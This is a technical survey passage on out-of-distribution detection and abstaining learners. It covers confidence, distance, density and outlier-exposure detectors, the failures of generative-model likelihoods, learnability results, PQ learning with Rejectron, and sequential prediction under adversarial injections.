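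Other detectors measure how far an input's features, the numbers in the layer just before the logits, are from those of the training examples. The Mahalanobis detector computes the average features of each class and how the features vary together, then measures how far a new input is from the nearest class average relative to that variation. If one feature normally varies by 10 units and another by 1, a deviation of 5 units is ordinary in the first and extreme in the second. Nearest-neighbour detectors measure the distance to the closest training examples, so they don't need to assume anything about how each class's features are distributed.

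A third method uses a generative model, which learns to produce new images like those in its training set. Many such models also assign a probability density to any image, so a detector can flag images with low density. This method needs no class labels.

The last method, outlier exposure, adds sample outliers to the classifier's training. With K classes, training minimizes

average loss on familiar examples + α × average loss on outliers,

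where the target for an outlier is a probability of 1/K for every class and α sets the weight of the outliers. A ten-class network that has learned this well gives an outlier about 10 per cent for each class, and a confidence threshold catches it. In a variant, designers add an extra class for "anything else" and label the outliers with it.

### Results on near and far inputs

Benchmarks usually set the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar inputs pass, then count the novel inputs that also pass, which are the detector's misses. Another measure, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random familiar input as more familiar than a random novel one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

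The table below compares two detectors on OpenOOD, a widely used collection of such tests. *AOE* (2026) reports the results for softmax response, averaged over several sets of novel images. The detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP, a network trained on captioned images from the web. Each of its rows shows one near set and one far set.

| Detector | Familiar images | Near images missed | Near AUROC | Far images missed | Far AUROC |
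|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | CIFAR-10 | 48% | 0.88 | 32% | 0.91 |
| Softmax response | CIFAR-100 | 55% | 0.80 | 59% | 0.78 |
| CLIP-based | CIFAR-10 | 37% (CIFAR-100) | 0.92 | 0% (handwritten digits) | 1.00 |
| CLIP-based | CIFAR-100 | 60% (CIFAR-10) | 0.84 | 0.01% (handwritten digits) | 1.00 |
| CLIP-based | ImageNet | 61% (NINCO, other objects) | 0.84 | 18% (textures) | 0.97 |

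The CLIP-based detector almost never mistakes a handwritten digit for a familiar photograph, but it misses most of the novel images in two of the three near tests. *Vision Also You Need* (2026), which uses a language model that also processes images, reports a miss rate of only 4.3 per cent on far inputs. These figures need some caution because CLIP's web pictures probably included handwritten digits. If so, the digits are novel only because they are missing from the list of familiar classes.

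Near inputs remain difficult for recent methods of other kinds. *DUO* (2026) uses diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Its average AUROC on near images is 0.835, compared with 0.794 for the next best method. Far inputs can also be difficult. When the familiar images came from CIFAR-100, softmax response missed slightly more far images than near ones.

No family of detectors is best on every kind of novel input. *CORE* (2026) compares several on the same small network, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set. Averaged over eight novel sets, the nearest-neighbour detector has an AUROC of 0.815, the energy score 0.803, softmax response 0.782 and Mahalanobis distance 0.663. But when the novel images come from CIFAR-10, softmax response does better than nearest neighbours, and Mahalanobis distance falls to 0.558, close to chance. The detector in *Attraction-Ranking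 Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) greatly improves results on far images, especially textures, but consistently worsens them on SSB-hard, a difficult near set. Results also depend on chance variation in training. In the same paper, softmax response missed an average of 57 per cent of images on one far set, with a standard deviation of almost 6 percentage points over three training runs.

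A detector that is good at finding novel inputs may be poor at finding the classifier's mistakes on familiar ones. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) tested how well different scores detect mistakes on CIFAR-10 and got an AUROC of 0.923 with softmax response but only 0.822 with a simple feature distance. Adding the distance to the confidence scores made them worse at detecting mistakes. He trained only one network, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but a designer who wants to detect both novel inputs and mistakes on familiar ones may need two scores.

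### False alarms when novelty is rare

Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are novel, and a detector flags 5 per cent of the familiar inputs and 80 per cent of the novel ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 inputs the detector flags are novel (14 per cent), and it misses another 20 novel inputs. The CLIP-based detector performs roughly this well on textures. On the near images from NINCO, it would catch only 39 of 100 novel inputs and miss 61, and only 7 per cent of its flags would be correct.

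Catching more novel inputs hardly changes the share of flags that are right. A detector that caught all 100 would still raise 495 false alarms, so 17 per cent of its 595 flags would be right. For half of the flags to be right at a catch rate of 80 per cent, the detector could flag only about 0.8 per cent of familiar inputs. If just 10 of the 10,000 inputs were novel, fewer than 2 per cent of the flags would be right at the original threshold.

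AUROC hides this problem because it does not depend on how common novel inputs are. Some benchmarks also contain a far higher share of novel inputs than a deployed system would receive. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) found test recordings, including some from NASA, in which a single anomaly fills more than half of the data. According to the paper, the probability of an anomaly in most real settings should be only slightly above zero.

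Whether a precision of 14 per cent is acceptable depends on how flagged inputs are handled. The filter reduces the proportion of the classifier's inputs that are novel from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, but withholds 5 per cent of familiar inputs. That is a good trade-off for a wildlife survey that can leave some entries blank. A doctor who has to review every flag would look at about seven cases for each novel one, and might start to dismiss flags without looking carefully.

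### Higher likelihood for the wrong images

Density under a generative model, which had looked like the most principled of the four methods, can be higher for novel inputs than for inputs like the training data. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers averaged 2.39, where a lower number means a higher density.

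Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions, so the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits. The density of a typical house-number image was therefore about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical photograph from Glow's training distribution. A filter that rejected low-density images would have rejected the photographs and passed the house numbers.

When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on pictures of clothing, it also assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing. They found the same effect in two other kinds of generative model and at every stage of training. But the effect was not symmetric, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

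Their own explanation is based on the mean and variance of the data. Suppose familiar images are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension, and novel images have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. The novel images lie closer to the centre, where the density is highest, so even a perfect model of the familiar images assigns them a higher log density than familiar ones, by an average of 0.54 bits per dimension.

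Later researchers looked for the cause in the models. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, blame the single Gaussian that most of these models use as their starting distribution. When they replaced it with a mixture of distributions, the likelihood of house numbers and digits fell. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that normalizing flows such as Glow learn mainly local correlations between pixels. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours in both house numbers and photographs of dogs, so these correlations reveal little about what an image shows. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem is worst when the novel images are simpler than the training images.

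Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, propose that samples may not usually fall in the region of highest density. For example, if 100 coins each have a 75 per cent chance of heads, the most probable single outcome is 100 heads, which is about 850 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 75 heads. But so many sequences have about 75 heads that almost every row of throws is one of them. These sequences make up the typical set. On this account, house numbers resemble the row of 100 heads, and a detector should flag unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones.

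Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, dispute this. The typical set is only one of many small sets that contain almost all the probability. Replacing one sequence of 75 heads with the row of 100 heads gives a set that is equally small and slightly more probable, so size and probability give no reason to treat 100 heads as the outlier. The typical-set account also implies that someone who kept sampling from the source of CIFAR-10 would eventually draw a house number. Zhang and colleagues find this implausible, although they admit that nobody can test it.

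They think the models are wrong about the house numbers, and they show that a small error is enough to make a model rank novel images above familiar ones. Suppose there are a million familiar images, all equally likely, and 10,000 novel ones that the familiar source never produces. A model wrongly gives 1 per cent of its total probability to the novel images. Each novel image then has a probability of 0.01/10,000, or one in a million, while each familiar image has 0.99/1,000,000, which is slightly less. The model ranks every novel image above every familiar one, but 99 per cent of the images it generates are familiar. With only 100 novel images, an error of 0.01 per cent would have the same effect. Good samples therefore do not show that a model's densities are reliable for novel images.

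Attempts to fix the score often make it fail on other inputs instead. One correction adjusts the score for how simple an image is, measured by how well a standard program can compress it. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) tests this correction on a model trained on pictures of clothing.

| Novel images | AUROC of plain likelihood | AUROC after the correction |
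|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.165 | 0.932 |
| Indoor and outdoor scenes (LSUN) | 1.000 | 0.508 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 0.490 |

This work's proposed method does well on all three test sets, with AUROCs of 0.909 on digits and 1.000 on the scenes and the noise. This shows that the trade-off can be avoided on a fixed list of test sets, but the list still leaves out most inputs a system could receive.

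### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a density model with no estimation error could fail to detect anomalies. A density is a probability per unit of length or volume, and the units depend on how someone chooses to describe the inputs.

Take a single number x from a standard Gaussian distribution, and describe it instead by z, the share of the distribution that lies below x. Each x has exactly one z, so the new description loses no information. When we change coordinates, we divide the density by the rate at which z changes with x:

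density of z = density of x ÷ (dz/dx).

But z grows with x at a rate equal to the density of x, so the division gives 1 everywhere.

| x | Density of x | z | Density of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.841 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.977 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.999 | 1 |

In the first description, x = 3 has a density about 90 times lower than x = 0, so a detector would probably flag it. In the second, every point has the same density, so the detector can't distinguish x = 3 from x = 0. A test based on the typical set fails too, because every point is equally typical.

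Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can give points almost any densities, including ones that reverse their original order. Even a change that preserves the overall distribution can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier. Since describing an object differently does not make it more or less anomalous, they conclude that density alone cannot define an anomaly.

Camera makers and the people who compile datasets choose how to encode colours and how far to shrink pictures, though they don't do this to mislead detectors. In one of Le Lan and Dinh's examples, nearly all the pixels in an image are dark and about one in a thousand is white. The white pixels look like the outliers, but the dark pixels are spread over many shades and the white ones over very few, so both have the same density. A perfect density model would flag neither group, but it would flag a rare shade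 of dark grey that is hard to see.

Zhang and colleagues reply that a change of coordinates cannot turn a density of zero into a positive one. If the familiar source never produces house numbers, a perfect model gives them zero density in every coordinate system, and the detector works. Le Lan and Dinh answer that a little Gaussian noise in the images makes every density positive, and that practical models spread some probability over all possible images. Zhang and colleagues' argument therefore depends on a strict separation between familiar and novel inputs, which real data may not have.

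### No test works against every alternative

Zhang and colleagues also prove an impossibility result, which applies to tests that score each input separately. For practically every such test, even if it uses the exact distribution of familiar inputs, there are novel sources that it detects no better than chance.

Suppose familiar inputs are throws of a fair die and novel inputs are throws of a die that always shows six. A fair die shows each number with probability 1/6, so a likelihood test would treat a six like any other throw. A test that flags sixes would detect the novel die, but it would flag a fair die just as often as one that shows six in one throw out of six and five in the rest.

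The proof also relies on the fact that very different inputs can share a score, because a score is a single number while an input may have thousands of dimensions. For a two-dimensional Gaussian, the density depends only on the distance from the centre. Zhang and colleagues construct a novel source by moving every point onto a diagonal line without changing that distance. The moved points look different on a plot, but their densities have the same distribution as before. A density threshold that flags 5 per cent of familiar points therefore also flags 5 per cent of the moved points.

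The result covers only tests that judge each input separately. A learner that compares a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs with the training set might still detect a difference, just as a hundred throws would expose a loaded die.

A more accurate model of the familiar inputs can make detection worse. Li, Lu and colleagues consider familiar inputs from a Gaussian with mean 0 and novel ones from a Gaussian with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The exact density of the familiar inputs falls on both sides of 0, so a density test treats −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, although 2 is far more likely to be novel. The test's AUROC is about 0.86. A wrong model that puts the mean of the familiar inputs far to the left would rank larger numbers as more suspicious and raise the AUROC to about 0.92. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect with images. They used one Glow model as the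 true source of familiar images and trained a second, less accurate one on its output. The second model separated the familiar images from photographs of celebrities with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the first model's density, which is the true one.

### What confidence and distance measure

Li, Lu and colleagues have a different objection to detectors built on classifiers. These detectors measure whether the classifier's features are unusual or whether its choice between labels is uncertain, which is not the same as measuring whether the input came from a different source from the training data.

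In one experiment, a network learned to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95 per cent accuracy and was then shown dogs. It had not needed features that distinguish cats from dogs to separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks, so the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

Larger networks learn more features, but the detector still has to select the ones that matter. Li, Lu and colleagues estimated how much a detector could achieve by training a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and novel images, which a real detector cannot do. Even with DINOv2, a very large network trained on pictures from across the internet, this classifier had an error of more than 5 per cent on a near set. They call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong, because their classifier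 could draw only straight boundaries and a more flexible one might do better. They also found that keeping only the most useful combinations of features improved the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the combinations that helped with one novel set made detection worse on others.

Confidence scores can fail to separate novel images from familiar ones in two ways. First, many ImageNet photographs show several things, so a network may reasonably have low confidence in any one label even when the picture is familiar. When Li, Lu and colleagues compared these photographs with novel ones, confidence scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6. Second, novel images can produce high confidence. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, confidence scores missed more than 60 per cent of novel images on average, and they detected pictures of striped textures no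 better than chance. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), which compares 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network, makes the first problem visible by reporting results separately for familiar images that the network classifies correctly and those it gets wrong.

Combining several classifiers does not solve the problem. Disagreement within an ensemble can show that the training data fit more than one rule, but it shrinks as familiar examples accumulate. In an experiment with three classes, Li, Lu and colleagues found that a method based on such disagreement became worse at detecting novel inputs as the training set grew. The version space has the same limitation, because all the rules that fit the training data on cats and dogs may classify an aeroplane as a dog.

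Outlier exposure addresses the right question more directly, but only for outliers similar to those used in training. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra class for "anything else". The extra class caught bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did not reliably catch hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. In another experiment, outlier exposure improved the detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10 per cent, because the network had learned to assign low confidence to images it could otherwise have classified.

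The scores still have some use despite these criticisms. Softmax response has an AUROC of around 0.8 or 0.9 in most of the benchmark tests, so it is related to novelty even if it does not measure it. Some of its apparent failures may also be harmless. A network trained on MultiNLI accepted more than 90 per cent of sentence pairs from another collection, SNLI, and Li, Lu and colleagues count these as misses. But SNLI uses the same task and the same three labels, so a classifier that accepts those pairs may well label them correctly.

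### Stating which novelty matters

A detector has to separate familiar inputs from novel ones, but familiar examples show it only the first kind. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when such examples are enough. They call detection learnable if some algorithm approaches the best possible detector as it gets more familiar examples, for every pair of familiar and novel sources under consideration. No algorithm can do this if every possible pair is allowed. Under some conditions, it remains impossible even when familiar and novel inputs never overlap.

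Fang and colleagues also prove that, if familiar and novel inputs do not overlap, detection is learnable for ordinary fully connected networks exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a small colour image can take 256³⁰⁷² values, so the result gives little idea of how many examples a designer needs. The researchers also find that detection is learnable for images that differ clearly from the familiar ones in both meaning and style, which agrees with the benchmarks on far inputs. They advise designing different detectors for different situations rather than expecting one to work for all of them.

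*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) works out which assumptions are enough to make OOD detection learnable. In the table, "in advance" means that the designer can calculate how many examples are needed before collecting any.

| Assumption about familiar and novel inputs | Learnable? | Number of examples known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
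| They never overlap | No | No |
| They are more than a distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if familiar inputs fill a region of limited size |
| They never overlap, and one of the two has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| They never overlap, and the familiar region is convex (has no dents or holes) | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| The same, and the familiar inputs also have a density | Yes | No |

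Their basic algorithm accepts an input only if no novel source that fits the assumptions and the training examples could have produced it. This rule is cautious in the same way as choosing the tightest rectangle. With a minimum distance τ, nothing within τ of a training example can be novel, so the detector accepts every input that close and flags the rest. It never accepts a novel input, and it wrongly flags fewer familiar inputs as the training examples fill the familiar region.

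However, the number of examples needed can be enormous. Suppose familiar inputs fill a square with sides of length 1, and τ is 0.1. If we divide the square into 225 equal square cells, any two points in a cell are within 0.1 of each other, so one example in each cell is enough. In ten dimensions, the same method needs about 10¹⁵ cells. Real inputs usually occupy only a small part of the space, which reduces the number, but a designer has to know that this is true of the inputs in question.

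The assumption also requires a distance that reflects the differences that matter. A slight movement of the camera can produce a larger distance between raw images than a small tumour does. Distances between learned features may be better, but the gap can disappear there too, as it did for the dogs that Li, Lu and colleagues' network represented like cats. Similarly, assuming a smooth density means assuming a limit on how quickly the density can change.

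Designers can instead describe the novel inputs they expect. If they write down a density for them, a detector can compare the two sources:

ratio = density under the novel source ÷ density under the familiar source.

A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Le Lan and Dinh's objection therefore doesn't apply to such ratios, which is why they recommend them. Zhang and Wischik's *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* also defends the ratios as a principled method, not just a repair for failed likelihoods. The complexity correction is one example, and it uses a compression program instead of an explicit model of novel images. Other researchers use a model of images in general, or a model trained on distorted copies of the familiar images.

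With the two Gaussians from before, the ratio at a point x is e^(2x−2), which is about 55 at x = 3. If 1 per cent of inputs are novel, the odds that this one is novel are 55 to 99, or a probability of about 36 per cent. The designer can weigh this probability against the drawbacks of abstaining, but has to supply both the base rate and the novel source. If the novel inputs have a mean of −2 instead, the detector still uses the original ratio, which is about 0.0003 at x = −3. It would then assign the lowest probabilities of novelty to the inputs most likely to be novel.

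It is realistic to have such a description in a factory that knows the defects its machines produce, or in a laboratory that can collect samples of the species its classifier does not cover. Li, Lu and colleagues think it is often unrealistic for self-driving cars, because the unexpected situations they encounter keep changing. An opponent who knows the description can also choose inputs that fall outside it.

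The tank classifier shows how specific the description may have to be. Its training set contained American tanks and sunlit photographs, but no American tanks in the sun. A detector trained on outliers such as lorries and aeroplanes would probably accept a photograph of one, because each feature is familiar separately. To choose outliers that would teach the detector to flag it, the designers would have to suspect that nationality and weather coincided in their photographs. In that case, they could photograph an American tank in the sun and add it to the training set with the right label.

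## Guarantees when the inputs may be anything

Designers who don't anticipate an American tank in the sun may still be able to collect unlabeled copies of the photographs that the classifier will have to sort. The learner can then search for a second rule that fits the training photographs as well as the first but disagrees with it about many of the new ones. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) uses this search to provide a guarantee that holds for any test inputs, even if an adversary picks them.

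### PQ learning

In PQ learning, the learner receives n labelled examples from a distribution P and n unlabelled inputs from a distribution Q, which may be anything. It produces a rule h and a region of inputs that it will answer. Two probabilities have to be small:

- the error on Q, which is the probability that the learner answers an input from Q and gets it wrong;
- the rejection rate on P, which is the probability that it refuses an input from P.

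The error on Q is the share of all test inputs that the learner answers wrongly, so it can be low even when selective risk is high. A learner that answers a tenth of the inputs from Q and gets a fifth of those answers wrong has a selective risk of 20 per cent but an error on Q of 2 per cent.

The definition doesn't limit refusals on Q, because the learner should refuse nearly everything if Q has nothing in common with P. But the rejection rate on Q exceeds the rate on P by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If new kinds of input replace one ordinary input in ten, the rejection rate rises by at most 10 percentage points.

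An example shows why the learner needs the unlabelled inputs. Suppose the true rule accepts the numbers in some unknown interval, and all the training examples are negative. The interval could lie in any gap between two examples, so a learner that sees no test inputs and never risks an error must refuse every new number. Now suppose the learner receives 100 test inputs, with 30 in one gap and the other 70 each in a gap of its own. It can refuse the 30 and answer "no" to the 70. The true interval fits inside a single gap, so at most one of those answers is wrong.

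Attacks can produce such crowds. A spammer who finds one image that a filter misclassifies can send thousands of copies. If the filter classifies each image separately, it will pass them all, however carefully its designers set the threshold.

### Rejectron and VC dimension

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, applies the same reasoning to any class of rules:

1. Train a rule h that fits all the labelled examples.
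2. Among the other rules that fit them, find the rule c that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet refused.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, refuse every input on which c and h differ, and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h to answer everything that remains.

In the interval example, h rejects every number. With ε at 5 per cent, the algorithm finds a rival interval that covers the crowded gap, so it abstains on the inputs there. Each remaining rival disagrees with h on only one test input, so the algorithm stops.

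The true rule is always among the candidates in step 2. If h were wrong about more than a fraction ε of the remaining test inputs, the true rule would disagree with it that often and the algorithm would not have stopped. Refusals on P are also rare. Each round refuses more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and a small number of rules defines the accepted region. That region includes all n training examples, which were drawn at random from P, and a region this simple that contains them is unlikely to leave out much of P.

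How many examples this takes depends on how rich the class is. A class shatters a set of inputs if its rules can label that set in every possible way, and its VC dimension d is the size of the largest set it shatters. Intervals can label two numbers in all four ways, but they cannot accept the outer two of three numbers and reject the middle one, so their VC dimension is 2. Rules with a single cut-off, such as "at least 5", have VC dimension 1, and both classes are infinite. Shattering d inputs takes at least 2ᵈ rules, so a class of a million rules has a VC dimension of at most 19.

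With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron's error on Q is at most 2ε\* and its rejection rate on P is at most ε\*, where

ε\* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

For d = 10, δ = 0.05 and a million examples of each type, the limits are 6.8 per cent for errors and 3.4 per cent for refusals. With 10,000 of each, the limits rise to 57 and 29 per cent, which is close to useless. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no algorithm can do better than order √(d/n). In ordinary learning, where P and Q are the same, the error is of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors.

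A second version of the guarantee covers an adversary who can inspect h and replace any number of ordinary test inputs. With a million examples and the same d and δ, the learner misclassifies at most about 2 per cent of the test set and would refuse to classify at most about 2 per cent of the original inputs.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simpler algorithm related to Rejectron on handwritten letters. They trained a classifier on eight lower-case letters, then built a test set in which half the images were slightly altered copies of one misclassified example of each letter. SelectiveNet, a network that decides from each image alone whether to abstain, had an error rate of 77 per cent on this set. The simpler algorithm trained a second classifier to distinguish training images from test images, and abstained on those it classified as test images. It achieved low error and abstained on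 few ordinary letters.

That second classifier is a novelty detector trained on the actual test inputs, so it may also reject novel inputs that h would classify correctly. The full Rejectron algorithm, like a KWIK learner, answers an unfamiliar input if the rival rules it has found agree with h on that input. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to programs that imitate an expert's actions and stop when rival policies disagree.

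### A fixed price for abstaining

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, return to Chow's approach of assigning a loss to each abstention, here α. Their learner considers every rule that fits the training examples and chooses its abstentions to minimize the highest loss it could have on the test set if any one of those rules were true. It can calculate this worst case without knowing P, Q or the true rule.

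For the same 100 test numbers, with α = 0.1, answering "no" to all of them could produce 30 errors. Refusing all of them has a loss of 10. If the learner refuses only the numbers in the crowded gap, the loss is 3 for the refusals and at most 1 for an error elsewhere, so at most 4 in total. Letting the learner abstain at random lowers the worst case only to 3.9.

The expected loss per test input is at most

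α × (total variation distance between P and Q) + 2d log₂(3n) / n.

With d = 10 and 10,000 examples, the second term is about 3 per cent, compared with Rejectron's 57 per cent limit on errors. This improvement is possible because Kalai and Kanade's learner minimizes one combined loss on the test inputs, while a PQ learner must also keep refusals on P below a separate limit. But the designer has to choose α, which can be as hard here as it was for the autopilot.

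### Rejecting the whole test set

Both algorithms must repeatedly find the rule that makes the fewest errors on a set of labelled inputs. Kalai and Kanade point out that this is NP-hard even for simple classes such as disjunctions, so probably no fast method works in all cases. They give a fast algorithm for linear regression, but for classification they rely on ordinary training methods to find a good enough rule.

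*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) makes the task easier by having the learner accept or refuse the test set as a whole, rather than point by point. The learner must meet two requirements with high probability. If it accepts the set, its rule must have an error of at most ε on the test distribution Q, and if Q is the same as the training distribution P, it must accept.

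One method compares averages of the features, and of products of several features, between the test set and P. If these averages match closely enough, a polynomial that fits the training labels will also do well on the test set. Another method learns a linear boundary so precisely that only a thin strip of inputs remains uncertain, then checks that few test inputs fall inside the strip. The test distribution can be anything, but the methods run quickly only if the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian.

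The drawback is that one unfamiliar group of patients could lead the learner to abstain on every patient in the hospital. The definition also lets the learner reject a test set over a harmless difference, because it requires acceptance only when the training and test distributions are identical.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, nonetheless proved that rejecting whole test sets is computationally no easier than PQ learning if the method must work for every training distribution. A PQ learner is simple to turn into a testable learner, which rejects the test set if the PQ learner refuses too much of it.

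The reverse is harder. If a testable learner rejects, it has reacted differently to the test inputs than it would have to inputs from P. If it used m inputs, Klivans and colleagues can extract from this reaction a test that distinguishes a single training input from a single test input slightly better than chance, by a margin of order 1/m. They combine many such weak tests to divide the inputs into regions, and the new PQ learner treats each region according to what it contains:

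- Where the testable learner accepts, the PQ learner uses the rule it returns for that region.
- Where nearly all inputs come from Q, the PQ learner refuses. These regions together contain at most a share ε of P.
- Where nearly all inputs come from P, the PQ learner may give any answer, because test inputs rarely fall there.

The total error on Q is then at most 2ε. A known obstacle also carries over through the equivalence, because testable learning of linear boundaries for every training distribution is at least as hard as learning rules of the form "A and B, or C and D", a long-standing open problem. Klivans and colleagues avoid this obstacle with a fast PQ learner for linear boundaries that can ask for the labels of inputs of its own choice before it sees the test set.

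### Injections into an ordinary stream

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, study a learner that receives T inputs one at a time and must respond to each as it arrives, as a doctor usually must with patients. In each round, an adversary either lets through an ordinary input, drawn from a fixed distribution, or injects any input it chooses. The learner answers or abstains and then sees the correct label, but it never learns which inputs were injected. Every wrong answer counts as a mistake, while an abstention counts only if the input was ordinary.

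Unlike a KWIK learner, this learner is not penalized for abstaining on injected inputs, and the ordinary inputs are predictable enough that it rarely needs to abstain on them.

Suppose a drug is toxic above some unknown dose. If the learner must always answer, the adversary can force unlimited mistakes by choosing doses between the highest known safe dose and the lowest known toxic one. A learner that abstains in this gap never gives a wrong answer. The nth ordinary dose falls in the gap only if it is closer to the cut-off than all earlier ordinary doses on its side, and the probability of this is at most 2/n. Over a million rounds, this adds up to fewer than 30 wrong abstentions on average. Doses injected by the adversary can only narrow the gap, because their labels are correct.

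Abstaining on every disagreement works badly for other classes. If the harmful doses form two separate intervals and one is rarely seen, that interval could lie almost anywhere, so the learner would abstain on nearly everything. Goel and colleagues suggest that the learner answer whenever the nearest known doses on both sides have the same label. Each mistake then reveals a new interval or a gap between intervals, so the learner makes at most two mistakes, and the number of wrong abstentions grows only with the logarithm of T.

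For any class with VC dimension d, a learner that knows the ordinary distribution can make at most about d² ln T mistakes and 6d expected wrong abstentions over T rounds. For d = 10 and a million rounds, the bounds are about 1,400 mistakes and 60 expected wrong abstentions.

### One measure of remaining doubt

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, reduce these limits to about 480 mistakes and two expected wrong abstentions. Let ρₖ be the probability that the rules in the version space shatter k fresh ordinary inputs. Their potential combines these probabilities into one number:

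Θ = 1 + βρ₁ + β²ρ₂ + … + βᵈρ_d,

where β is a number the designer chooses. For each input, the learner calculates what Θ would become if the label were "yes" and if it were "no". It abstains if both values are above three quarters of the current Θ. Otherwise it gives the answer with the larger value.

If that answer is wrong, the true label leads to the smaller value, so Θ falls by at least a quarter. Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)ᵈ and never falls below 1, because the true rule always remains. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

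d ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3).

Blanchard and colleagues limit wrong abstentions by showing that the two possible values of Θ add up to at most the current Θ plus an extra term. This term measures how often the remaining rules shatter the new input together with k fresh ordinary ones. An abstention requires the two values to add up to more than 1.5Θ, so the extra term must be larger than Θ/2. When the new input is itself ordinary, it and the k others form a set of k + 1 ordinary inputs, so the extra term averages ρ₁ + βρ₂ + β²ρ₃ + ..., which is at most Θ/β. It therefore exceeds Θ/2 with probability at most 2/β, and the expected number of wrong abstentions over T rounds is at most 2T/β. Setting β = T = 1,000,000 and d = 10 gives the two limits above.

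In the drug example, ρ₁ is the share p of ordinary doses that fall in the gap, and Θ = 1 + βp. While the gap is wide, no dose can split it into two parts that both keep three quarters of Θ, so the learner answers, and each mistake at least halves the gap. The learner starts to abstain only after p has fallen below one in a million, which takes at most about 20 mistakes. The adversary can keep injecting doses into the gap, but ordinary doses almost never fall there.

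### When the ordinary distribution is unknown

The learner has to know the probabilities ρₖ very precisely. Edelman and Goel (2026) note in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that Goel and colleagues' algorithm, which uses the same probabilities, would need T^O(d) samples to estimate them in the obvious way. If the exponent were just d, a million rounds (T = 10⁶) in ten dimensions (d = 10) would require 10⁶⁰ samples.

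They also prove that without knowing the distribution of ordinary inputs, a learner does much worse, even at VC dimension 1. In their example, each rule accepts the points on one path through a tree, from the root to a leaf. Over a million rounds, the adversary can divide the stream into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 inputs. All the inputs in a block are branches from one point on the true path, and only one branch in 1,000 continues it. Until that branch appears, answering "no" to a new branch has at least a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong. One random block contains the ordinary inputs, and the rest are injected. The learner cannot tell which block is the ordinary one, so each abstention also has a one in 1,000 chance of counting as an error. Whatever the learner does, these risks add up to several hundred expected errors. A learner that knew the ordinary distribution could abstain without penalty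 in the other 999 blocks.

*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first method for this setting that works for every class with finite VC dimension, if the adversary fixes its injections in advance. Over T rounds, the method's mistakes grow like T^(3/4), which is about 32,000 in a million rounds, ignoring constant factors.

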